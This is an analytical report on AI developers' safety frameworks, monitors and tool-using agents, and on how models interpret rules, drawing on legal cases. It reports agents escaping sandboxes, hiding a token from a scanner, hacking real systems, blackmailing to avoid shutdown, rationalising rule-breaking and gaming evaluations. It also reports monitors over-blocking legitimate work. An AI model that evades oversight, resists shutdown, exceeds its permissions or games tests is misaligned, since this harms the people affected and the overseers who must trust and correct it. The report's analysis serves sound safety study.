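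ChatGPT agent also did not always follow OpenAI's restriction. In tests of high-stakes financial tasks such as transfers, it refused 89 percent of the time, compared with 92 and 98 percent for two versions of Operator, OpenAI's earlier browsing agent.

### Judging a model or a model with tools

AI companies also publish safety frameworks, which set out how they test for dangerous capabilities and what precautions the results require. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It applies only to "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

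The framework has two thresholds, "High" for systems that significantly increase an existing danger and "Critical" for systems that create a new kind of danger. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give a novice enough help, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered, to create a known biological or chemical threat.

The thresholds mostly refer to what "the model" can do, but the framework's scope depends on deployments. It covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already dealt with. OpenAI lists four examples:

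- every frontier model that it plans to release;
- any agent that substantially advances the state of the art, including significant agents that only its own staff use;
- a change to how it deploys an existing model, such as a major new feature, that makes the earlier safety reports no longer reasonably applicable;
- a minor update or distilled model that turns out to be unexpectedly capable.

The third example largely covers a chatbot that gains a browser and a code runner, because OpenAI has to test again once the old results no longer fit the product. OpenAI is more lenient with distilled models. If the original model was below the High threshold, the company ordinarily requires nothing further unless it has reason to suspect a significant jump in capability.

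The testing rules also take tools into account. Testers should use the model's highest settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolding. Even so, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, because someone may later build better scaffolding. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, decides whether the framework covers a doubtful case. This is faster than going to court, but the people who interpret the rules work for the company the rules restrict.

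### ChatGPT agent and the biology threshold

OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology and chemistry, the first of its products to get this classification (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI called the decision a precaution and said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The agent scored higher than OpenAI's earlier models on questions about fixing failed laboratory protocols, but lower than the median expert, who scored 42 percent. It did no better than those models on a set of virology questions, although all of them beat the average human score of 40 percent.

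Tools helped most with tasks that required reading many sources. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave the agent ten very hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature. The agent answered four correctly, while o3, an earlier OpenAI model, averaged 1.5. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which somewhat biases the comparison in the agent's favour. But the agent also failed 15 hard virology questions chosen in the same way, just as o3 had, so its better result on the literature questions probably has something to do with searching.

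OpenAI also asked seven outside experts to spend a few hours with a version of the agent that did not refuse. They thought it could reduce days of research to minutes, especially for graduate students with laboratory experience, but they also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. The agent was weaker at carrying out tasks than at answering questions.

The test closest to the threshold's wording involved contractors with scientific backgrounds outside biology. They took hour-long quizzes, with and without the agent, on producing anthrax and abrin, a plant toxin. With the agent, the average score rose from 44.7 to 50.5 percent on abrin and fell from 37.8 to 36.9 percent on anthrax. OpenAI concluded that the agent did not have a large effect.

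This result is modest evidence that the product was safe to release, but very little evidence about whether the model was below the threshold. OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect, of 0.6 standard deviations. The contractors also used a pre-release version of the product, and OpenAI describes the exercise as a test of its safeguards. If the safeguards worked, the contractors should have gained little even if the underlying model could have helped them a lot.

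OpenAI acted without proof more because of the trend across its models than because of this model alone. Its previous models had already been close to the High threshold, and OpenAI thought that several improvements together could take a model over it, even if each might look minor on its own. A company that waited for one release to show a decisive jump might never see one, and would keep treating each model as only slightly more capable than the last.

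This reasoning is sound when the threshold marks a very serious harm and needless safeguards would do much less damage than missing ones. *Risky Business*, published by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision as a model for other developers. OpenAI followed its own precedent when it released GPT-5, classifying the reasoning version as High "similarly to ChatGPT agent" and again saying it lacked definitive evidence. The second decision suggests that tools were not essential to the first. Neither decision shows where the threshold lies, so a future OpenAI team that wanted to classify a model below it would have little guidance.

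### What the classification triggered

A High classification in biology requires stronger protection against model theft and safeguards against misuse before release. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse all help with weapons and to withhold detailed, usable instructions for research that could serve either medicine or weapons. It also added two automated monitors. A fast one flags content related to biology, and a slower one, a reasoning model, determines whether the user may see the answer. To adapt the chatbot rule to an agent, the monitors needed to check tool calls as well as user messages and final answers, and they do.

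Outsiders attacked these defences before the release. Sixteen testers with relevant doctorates made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. The UK government's AI Security Institute found seven general ways around the safeguards. OpenAI says it patched all seven, and that for each of the 16 submissions it either fixed the problem or decided on review that the content was allowed.

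The safeguards also block legitimate work. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the slower monitor caught about 84 percent of the dangerous material, but about 35 percent of what it flagged was acceptable. It may well stop a vaccine researcher. OpenAI planned to give vetted researchers a less restricted version, which is a sensible way to limit the disruption to legitimate work.

### From release to internal use

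Many of these safeguards apply only when a company releases a model. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model with High capability in biology needs safeguards against misuse before external deployment. A model with High capability in cybersecurity also needs safeguards before large-scale internal use. Only a model with Critical capability needs safeguards during development, whatever the company plans to do with the model.

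Release is a reasonable proxy if the main danger is a malicious customer, because customers can't misuse a model before it is released. It is a poor proxy for the danger that an agent will do harm on its own while working for its developer, as several agents did in 2026.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model built to work unsupervised for very long periods. A limited group of staff had been using it. In one test, the model tried to improve a public benchmark for training small language models. OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour looking for a flaw in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then posted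 to GitHub.

In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt after detecting an authentication token, which works like a password. The model then split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, so the scanner never received the whole token.

The framework's wording already covered significant agents used only internally, so the main problem was probably the required tests rather than the scope. OpenAI had built those tests for models that stop sooner, and some of its controls checked each action separately. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session.

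OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour and missed only low-severity cases. One of these was a failed attempt, made for no good reason, to get into computers assigned to other employees. Some security teams might rate that attempt as more severe. OpenAI restored limited access and said it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

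### From internal use to training and testing

The day after OpenAI published this account, it disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, which had happened during an evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and on its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest. It had not monitored all training runs or all other uses of models with tools.

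OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools. If the monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the monitored work.

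This rule depends on what the model can do and whether it has tools, which indicate the risk of an agent escaping much better than whether the model has been released. By September, OpenAI was arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November, it set out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

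Anthropic had a harder problem because it had deliberately turned off its safeguards. Its released models come with classifiers that block work such as writing malware. Testing how well a model can hack requires removing those classifiers, since otherwise the test would measure the classifiers rather than the model's ability. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models that broke into three organisations were running without the classifiers when a misconfigured test environment gave them internet access.

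Extending the release safeguards to these tests would have defeated the purpose of testing. To protect outsiders, Anthropic instead paused cyber evaluations and built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape the test environment or for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The tests can still measure how well the model hacks inside the test environment. Anthropic deployed a similar classifier in its higher-risk training environments, most of which were running again by the end of August.

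It also asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to check that the sandbox is sealed before each evaluation, confirm that the task can be solved, and monitor the model as it works. It asked them to tell the model "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". In the July incidents, Claude had been told that it had no internet access, which was false and may have led it to doubt that the systems it found were real.

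Anthropic admits that its earlier security work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". In a harsher letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, noted that the earliest incident, in April, went undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic did not begin reviewing its records until two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. In a later assessment, Anthropic conceded that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests, including a broken hacking exercise with no legitimate solution.

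Safeguards can also miss people who are neither customers nor staff. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which draws on Anthropic's own report, the classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months from May 2025. A contractor can misuse a model as easily as a customer can, so the purpose of the classifiers clearly applied to their conversations too.

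### The power to narrow a rule

A company that can quickly extend its own rules can also quickly weaken them. Critics accused Anthropic of doing so in February 2026, when it dropped from its Responsible Scaling Policy a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, saying that the risk did not meet its criteria for severe harm and that its other policies would address it. Exceptions can have a similar effect. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to agree on different restrictions with some government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate.

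*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the framework leaves the chief executive free to deploy more dangerous systems. The framework's text partly supports this, because OpenAI's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. In the ChatGPT agent decision, the company did more than its evidence strictly required, but that does not guarantee it will do so again.

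In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had promised to halt further development of any model with Critical capability until it had specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post about the 2025 version, pointed out that those safeguards were still unspecified. When OpenAI found in August 2026 that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, it paused much of its work on the model but continued the training and evaluations that met security requirements it had written in the preceding weeks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that it was still rewriting the framework. OpenAI had said all along that it expected to update the framework before reaching this level. But an outsider can't easily tell whether it kept its promise or relaxed it, because the company was still writing the standard while its model approached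 the threshold.

The companies' main answer is that a promise to act alone may not make anyone safer, because one developer's restraint prevents less harm if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without safeguards. The Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards in that situation, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI publicly discloses the change, and its safeguards remain stronger than the competitor's. Anthropic says it would prefer a verifiable, industry-wide slowdown. The companies' argument is a fair one against promising to pause regardless of what others do, but it does not explain why the developer should be the one to judge whether the overall risk has risen.

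Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets out some of the company's main safety goals, partly to help its departments coordinate. Publishing them also makes it easier for outsiders to notice when the company misses or drops one.

In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, when he said it would equal an employee's. Even with full access, the assessors could only report that a rule had stopped serving its purpose, and OpenAI would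 still decide whether to change it.

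## AI models that must decide whether a rule covers a new situation

Anthropic publishes a long document, its constitution, on how its models should behave, and trains them to follow it. OpenAI does the same with its Model Spec. Neither document can list every situation a model will meet. When an agent encounters a tool or request that the document's writers never considered, the model has to decide whether a rule applies, often within seconds and with nobody to consult. A court deciding whether a law applies would hear both sides first, and a higher court could correct its mistakes.

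Models also interpret rules during training. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises draft answers against a principle picked at random, revises them, and learns from the revisions. A model then judges which of two answers better fits a principle, and these judgements become the reward in further training. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) points out that both steps depend on how the model interprets the principle, which nobody checks. A rule such as "minimize harm" might cover only physical injury in one judgement and damage to someone's reputation in the next, and training would reward both readings.

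One example of the problem is a conversation in which GPT-4 controlled an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. An earlier passenger had mentioned a lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple got in and insisted on going to the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in the lift to keep them safe. It later let them out, reasoning that longer confinement might do more harm than good. Asimov's wording arguably permits both decisions.

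### Measuring disagreement

To find out how often models read the same rule differently, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from the 2023 version of Claude's constitution. They asked five open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, whether chatbot replies complied with each rule. The replies came from WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations. The researchers narrowed these to about 166,000 English conversations of moderate length and randomly chose 5,000 as a test set. They screened all 56 rules on 1,000 of the 5,000 and used the rest only for the rules that caused the most disagreement.

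They measured disagreement as entropy:

D = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Here p(y) is the share of interpreters who give answer y, and the sum runs over the possible answers. The study's scoring implies base-2 logarithms, so D is 0 when everyone agrees on a yes-or-no question and 1 when they split evenly.

Suppose the five models judge whether a reply shows enough caution. If four say yes and one says no, then

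D = −(0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) ≈ 0.72

A split of three to two gives about 0.97. If the models agree on two conversations, split four to one on a third and three to two on a fourth, the average is (0 + 0 + 0.72 + 0.97) / 4 ≈ 0.42.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, this happened in more than 85 percent of conversations. One rule required replies to recognise a right to equality and fair treatment, and the other required replies to indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit.

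These figures probably reflect disagreement about whether the rule applies as much as disagreement about what it means. Many chatbot conversations are about ordinary things, and it is hard to say whether a reply about a spreadsheet formula indicates a desire solely for humanity's benefit. One model might decide that the reply complies because the rule doesn't apply, while another might decide that it doesn't comply because it indicates no such desire. As He and colleagues observe, Constitutional AI has no step in which the model first decides whether the rule covers the situation.

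When a broad and a narrow reading of a rule led to opposite verdicts, all five models usually chose the broad one, but not for every rule. Most read a rule against offending non-western traditions narrowly and a rule about minimising existential risks broadly. A developer who replaced one judging model with another could therefore change what a rule means in training without editing its text.

### Two remedies

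He and colleagues tried to reduce disagreement by instructing all five models to use the same method of interpretation. They tested twelve methods borrowed from law. One follows the text closely, one follows the purpose, and ten are narrower conventions, such as not adding what a text leaves out. On the five rules that had divided the models most, disagreement was at or near its highest when they had no instructions. How much a method helped depended on the rule. Many methods helped with a rule about not making assumptions about the user, but only a few with the one about humanity's benefit.

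Allowing fewer methods of interpretation can sometimes increase disagreement, although the paper argues that it cannot. If ten of twelve interpreters say yes, entropy is about 0.65, but if a developer kept only four methods, two of which say yes and two no, entropy would rise to 1. The experiment is better evidence for the remedy than the theory is.

The other remedy was to rewrite the rules. The researchers simulated twelve interpreters by prompting one model with each of the twelve methods in turn, and a smaller model proposed new wordings. In one version, the smaller model wrote ten candidates per round for up to ten rounds, and the researchers kept the candidate from each round that produced the least disagreement. In another, they trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning, rewarding agreement and penalising large edits. The table gives the best results for five rules, measured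 on all 5,000 conversations.

| Subject of the rule | Original demand | Revised demand | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture and slavery | Discourage and oppose them | Don't promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, family and property | Respect them | Don't infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and religion | Respect it | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
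| Threats to humanity | Minimise them | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks for humanity | Minimise them | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The average would be 0.413 if every conversation had one dissenter out of twelve, and 0.033 if about one conversation in twelve had one.

The first three revisions turn a duty to do something into a duty not to do something. A cake recipe neither opposes nor promotes slavery, so it is somewhat unclear whether the recipe complies with the original rule, but it clearly complies with the revised one. But a chatbot that says nothing when a user praises slavery might break the original rule and comply with the revised one. Most of the seven people who compared the wordings saw no substantial change of meaning in the chosen revisions, although the paper concedes that the meaning of the slavery rule shifted.

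Low entropy also doesn't show that the interpreters are right, since all twelve would agree perfectly if they thought every reply broke the rule. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee a match with what the rule's author intended, that they chose the twelve methods ad hoc, and that rule-makers sometimes have good reasons to leave a rule open. They tested one rule at a time, on conversations rather than agents. They also tried each remedy on a different set of five rules, so the results don't show which remedy works better.

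### The letter and the spirit

Anthropic's 2026 constitution asks Claude to interpret the document in the way that makes it most coherent, given its wording, its explanations and Anthropic's broader intentions. OpenAI's Model Spec asks models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its literal words. Both companies want their models to consider purpose, perhaps more than most people do.

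In *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues (2022) asked people in 15 countries which behaviour violated a rule when the rule's letter and spirit diverged. People mostly went by the letter, but how strongly they did so varied a lot between countries because their moral views of the behaviour influenced their answers to different degrees. Legal experts were more inclined than laypeople to set their moral views aside.

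One experiment by Hannikainen and colleagues suggests why. Giving pairs of people who could not communicate an incentive to choose the same answer made them read rules more literally. The researchers, whose studies had 5,794 participants in total, conclude that people whose moral views differ can easily agree on a rule's literal meaning. A model may reasonably favour the text for the same reason, since thousands of its copies may have to apply a rule in the same way.

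Language models give roughly the same answers as people about whether a rule covers a new situation. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, used short stories about everyday rules, including Hart's ban on vehicles in the park. In one story, a restaurant bans dogs to stop unruly pets from disturbing customers. A blind man's well-trained guide dog violates the rule's text but not its purpose, and a badly behaved monkey does the reverse. The researchers compared 115 people with 240 runs each of four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. To rule out memorised answers, they also wrote new stories after the models' training data ended.

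Both the text of a rule and its purpose affected whether people and models judged that someone had broken it. On a seven-point scale, people's agreement that the rule was broken rose by about 3.1 points when the text was violated in the old stories, and by 2.8 in the new ones. The models also gave the text less weight in the new stories, and the purpose more. The effect of purpose ranged from 1.7 to 2.6 points across the models in the old stories and from 2.4 to 3.2 in the new ones. Nobody had predicted this shift, and its cause is unclear. It could matter for agents if unfamiliar cases generally push models towards purpose, but four stories about dogs, shoes, vehicles and hunting are weak evidence that they do.

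A follow-up with four smaller, more recent models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, found much the same pattern. When the researchers changed the instructions or reversed the scale, the models' average answers still correlated closely with people's (median about 0.91).

Models differ in how they handle cases where a rule's text and purpose conflict. In a test with yes-or-no answers, Claude 3 Opus was close to a textualist. It found a violation in 89 to 98 percent of cases that violated only the text, and in 18 to 24 percent of cases that violated only the purpose. Gemini Pro 1.5 followed the text less closely, finding a violation in 54 to 70 percent of the text-only cases and 46 to 49 percent of the purpose-only cases.

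Thinking longer also seems to affect people and models differently. People who had to wait 15 seconds before answering relied more on the rule's text than people who had to answer within four seconds. When Nunes and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of several models, most showed no detectable change, but GPT-oss and Claude Sonnet 5 relied somewhat more on the rule's purpose. In all these experiments, the models judged what somebody else had done and had no task of their own that the rule interfered with.

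Small differences in wording can matter more when the model has to comply with the rule itself. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) varied the verb in a regulation and ran each version 25 times. With the weakest enforcement, xAI's Grok complied in every run when the verb was "expects" and in 8 percent of runs when it was "recommends". OpenAI's GPT-OSS complied in every run with all seven verbs. Grok's reading is defensible, because a recommendation is optional in ordinary English. But if a developer writes "we recommend" out of politeness, one model may treat the rule as binding while another ignores it.

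### From conversation to tools

A model may interpret a rule correctly in conversation and still break it when using a tool. The two studies of refusals described at the start of this report found this in every model they tested and suggest some reasons for it.

Cartagena and Teixeira found that whether a model makes forbidden tool calls depends heavily on the developer's instructions. When told to use its tools freely, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call alongside 211 of its 266 written refusals. When told to check that each call was authorised, it avoided forbidden calls in 73 percent of runs, up from 31 percent under neutral instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better, rising from 80 to 95 percent, but largely because it called no tools in about three quarters of the neutral runs. In neutral runs where a model called at least one tool, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11 to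 24 percent of the time.

In the study, blocking the forbidden calls did not detectably reduce how often the models attempted them, but it did keep much of the private data out of their answers. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) also found refusals alongside prohibited calls. It separates unsafe advice, attempted calls that something blocks, and actual changes to the outside world. A developer who counts only actual changes could conclude that a model follows the rules when a barrier is blocking its attempts to break them.

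Gupta and colleagues looked for an explanation inside five open-weight models. Earlier research had found that a pattern in a model's internal numbers, called a refusal direction, is strong when the model is about to decline a request. In four of the five models, this pattern was weaker when tools were available. The weaker it was, the more likely the model was to make an unsafe call. Restoring the pattern to its level in chat prevented between 13 and 90 percent of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly because the model then called no tool. The pattern therefore explains part of the gap, but strengthening it is a crude fix because it makes an agent less useful as well as safer.

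Anthropic traced a similar gap to its training data. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the models' safety training had consisted of conversations without tools. That had been enough for chatbots but not for agents, and the researchers think the models fell back on what they had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI.

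Adding tool descriptions to the training conversations helped a little, even though the tools were useless for the requests. This suggests that developers don't need to anticipate every tool. Training on conversations alone also worked very well when the conversations were about the right subject.

### Rules with reasons and rules without

Anthropic's constitution explains most of what it asks for, on the theory that a model that understands the reasons will handle unforeseen situations better. It also lists a few absolute prohibitions that Claude should follow however good the argument against them seems. OpenAI's Model Spec also gives reasons and worked examples, but it relies more on a ranking of whose instructions take priority among OpenAI, the developers who build on its models, and users.

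Kutasov and colleagues tested the theory on Claude Sonnet 4, using three fictional scenarios that gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague for a crime. On average, it misbehaved 22 percent of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of a model refusing to misbehave in very similar scenarios reduced this rate only to 15 percent. The researchers then generated new examples in which the model also explained its values and why it was refusing. Training on these reduced the rate to about 3 percent, and training on a larger set reduced it to about 1 percent.

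The most surprising result came from training on a smaller set of conversations in which the model only advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. The model used no tools and had nothing at stake, yet this training worked as well as the largest set of examples with about a twenty-eighth of the text. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, as misbehaviour rose to 19 percent when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit the constitution.

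Reasons may not account for all of the improvement. To get the better explanations, the researchers had prompted the model to be transparent, follow established rules, object openly to unjust ones and leave the final decision to humans, so training on those explanations may have taught deference as much as understanding. Anthropic was also testing its own model with its own methods, and the paper says these methods would not necessarily stop a model from cheating if training rewarded cheating.

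*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) tested that situation. The researchers trained OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions with the same five rules, which included avoiding harm, being honest and never gaming an evaluation. One gave no reasons. Another said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them. A third derived the other rules from a rule to favour America, explaining, for example, that America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. The researchers then rewarded the models for breaking the rules.

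The reasons made little difference. Halfway through training that rewarded certain harmful answers, models trained on a constitution gave those answers 60 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for the original model after the same training. By the end, the rates were about the same, whichever constitution the model had learned. The constitution-trained models also learned to cheat in coding tasks that rewarded cheating. Adding conversations that rewarded them for following the constitution, including some about not gaming a metric, didn't reduce this cheating.

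These results contradict Anthropic's less than they seem to. The researchers here deliberately and heavily rewarded the opposite of what the reasons had taught, which Anthropic's later training did not do. They also used one small model and trained it once on each constitution. A reason helps with a new case only if it explains where the rule stops, and a constitution that forbids harm because harm would make America lose its lead in AI doesn't explain what counts as harm.

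### Reasoning a way out

The main worry about letting models consider a rule's purpose is that they will use it to avoid following the rule. A model trying to finish a task can nearly always describe the purpose in a way that makes the rule seem irrelevant. An agent told not to touch the production database might decide that the rule exists to prevent outages, that its change is harmless, and that the rule therefore doesn't apply.

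There is good evidence that models sometimes excuse harmful answers by arguing that the rules don't apply. In Khursheed and colleagues' experiment, learning a constitution did not stop models from giving harmful answers after training that rewarded them, but it did teach the models to make this excuse. By the end of that training, the reasoning behind 92 percent of the constitution-trained models' harmful answers argued that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34 percent for the original model after the same training.

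The models' excuses were mostly about what the words in their rules meant, though. One model decided that a home-made blade was only a small weapon. Another, asked about using stolen credit cards, noted that its rule covered "serious harm" and that nobody would be physically hurt. Models trained on rules alone argued this way about as often as models that had learned the reasons for them. A developer who leaves out the reasons so that a model can't use them as excuses will probably find that it argues about definitions instead.

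A model can also avoid a rule without reinterpreting it, by concluding that the facts put its situation outside the rule. Khursheed and colleagues note that in one of the break-ins during Anthropic's hacking tests, a Claude model kept attacking real computers after arguing that they were simulated. A rule against attacking real systems would not cover a simulation. Cartagena and Teixeira describe a different case, in which Claude recognised an attempt to manipulate it and resolved not to help, but then requested four secret credentials anyway, reasoning that the access controls would stop it if necessary. By a rough keyword count, Claude recognised a problem and then acted anyway in 87 percent of its failures.

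The reply to this worry is that reading rules literally also fails, and often does in new situations. If a model reads "do not write abusive messages" literally, the rule does not stop it from running software that sends them. Similarly, a rule against using a particular tool, read literally, does not stop the model from using an unfamiliar tool that does the same thing.

Literal readers tend to miss cases that a restriction should cover, while purposive readers can rationalize exempting cases that it does cover. A model could therefore use a restriction's purpose to extend it to cases its wording misses, but not to exempt cases its wording covers.

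### Extend alone, ask before relaxing

Under an asymmetric policy, a model may apply a restriction on its own conduct to a new situation whenever the restriction's purpose seems to fit, but it must ask someone before deciding that a restriction doesn't apply.

Suppose a company has an agent move its customer records to a new system under two rules: it must not email customers, and it must not delete anything in the archive folder. The agent finds that it could notify customers inside the company's app. The first rule doesn't mention in-app notifications, but its purpose is presumably to avoid bothering customers. The agent also notices that it saved one of its own temporary files in the archive by mistake. The second rule forbids deleting the file, though nobody is likely to want it.

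| How the agent reads the rules | Notify customers in the app? | Delete its own file from the archive? |
|---|---|---|
| By their words alone | Yes | No |
| By their purpose alone | No | Yes |
| By the asymmetric policy | No | Asks first |

Only the asymmetric policy avoids both possible mistakes, at the cost of one question.

Whether an agent should ask before deleting a file depends partly on the odds that somebody needs it. If there is a 2 percent chance that somebody does, and losing the file would cost $10,000, deleting it has an expected cost of $200, far more than the cost of a moment of an employee's time. If the chance is 0.01 percent, the expected cost is $1 and the question is hardly worth asking. But the agent estimates the odds itself, and if its training has pushed it towards finishing tasks, its estimate may well be too low. A firm rule to ask protects against this error, which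 the agent can't see in its own reasoning. The agent doesn't need to be very suspicious of arguments for more caution, since rewards for finishing tasks seldom push it in that direction.

Anthropic's constitution already contains a similar asymmetry, in that Claude should examine requests to relax its default behaviour more closely than requests to be more careful. When a task runs into an obstacle, Claude should also be especially careful about concluding that a safeguard doesn't apply or that a situation isn't real. The prompt that produced the best explanations in Kutasov and colleagues' experiment took a similar approach, instructing the model to argue against a rule it found unjust but leave the decision to people. In one resulting example, the model thought a performance measure was unfair, but it refused to alter the records and planned to document its objection and raise it through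 the proper channels. This evidence is suggestive at best, since no experiment seems to have compared the asymmetric policy directly with its alternatives.

The policy works only for restrictions on what the model itself does. When GPT-4 extended a duty to prevent harm by locking two people in a lift, it restricted their freedom rather than its own. In a more realistic example mentioned by He and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried during tests to report users to the authorities when it judged their conduct egregiously immoral, which Anthropic had not explicitly trained it to do. A vague principle about humanity's long-term safety could encourage that sort of initiative. If extending a rule would have the model take action against someone, the model should ask first, as it would before relaxing a rule.

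Extending restrictions freely can also keep an agent from doing its job. A model can look very safe by doing very little, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when it called no tools, but a customer who pays for an agent wants the records moved. If the agent also refused to write to the new system because that might affect customers, the policy would have failed. Reporting each extension would help, because the company could then tell the agent that in-app notifications are fine.

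Sometimes nobody is available to answer. The agent can leave the temporary file where it is and mention it in the morning. An agent that looks after a vaccine refrigerator and needs approval to change the temperature is in a harder position if the refrigerator starts to warm up at night. It is better for the company to write an exception for such emergencies in advance, because an agent that may invent its own exceptions in emergencies has a reason to classify situations as emergencies.

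The most serious difficulty is that a model may not recognise that it is relaxing a rule. The model that called a blade a small weapon treated the question as one about what "serious harm" means, not as a claim to an exception from the harm rule, so on a literal reading of the policy it had nothing to ask about. The duty to ask must therefore apply whenever the model argues that a restriction doesn't cover something it is about to do, whether the argument is about the rule's purpose, its wording or the facts. That would produce some unnecessary questions, which a developer could reduce by recording the answers and giving them to the model as examples, much as Anthropic's help page does for its customers.

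## When not to extend a rule, and who should decide

Whether to extend a rule depends on what happens to the people it would then cover, as well as on the danger it addresses. A court that reads a criminal law too broadly can imprison someone for an act the law didn't clearly forbid, whereas a model that applies a restriction on itself too broadly mostly wastes some of its owner's time. Some rules should therefore apply only to what their wording covers, even when their purpose clearly extends further.

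### Fair warning

William McBoyle transported an aeroplane from Illinois to Oklahoma, knowing it was stolen. A federal Act of 1919 made it a crime to take a stolen motor vehicle across a state line, and defined "motor vehicle" as a car, truck, motorcycle "or any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". An aeroplane propels itself and doesn't run on rails. The trial court sentenced McBoyle to three years in prison and a $2,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction, with one judge dissenting.

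The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction in *McBoyle v. United States* (1931). Justice Holmes admitted that people sometimes use "vehicle" for things that fly, but said that in everyday speech the word "calls up the picture of a thing moving on land". All the vehicles the Act named moved on land, and Congress had left out aeroplanes even though they were well known in 1919. Holmes conceded that thieves seldom study a statute before they steal, but he thought the law should still warn people where the line is, in "language that the common world will understand". He refused to extend the Act on a guess that Congress would have chosen broader words if it had thought about aircraft.

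The Act's purpose supported the conviction. Car thieves had been escaping local police by crossing state lines, and a thief could cross them faster in an aeroplane. Congress added aircraft to the Act in 1945, fourteen years after the decision.

European law has a similar principle. In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights said that courts may not extend a criminal offence by analogy to the defendant's detriment. But it can be hard to tell an analogy from an ordinary interpretation. German and Dutch courts disagreed about whether their theft statutes covered electricity, although both countries required a statute before anyone could be punished. In the 1890s, Germany's highest court held that tapping someone's electricity was not theft, because the criminal code required the thief to take a "thing" and electricity was not one. The legislature created a separate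 offence in 1900. In 1921, the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the theft conviction of a dentist who had tampered with his meter, because it considered electricity a "good" that people could steal.

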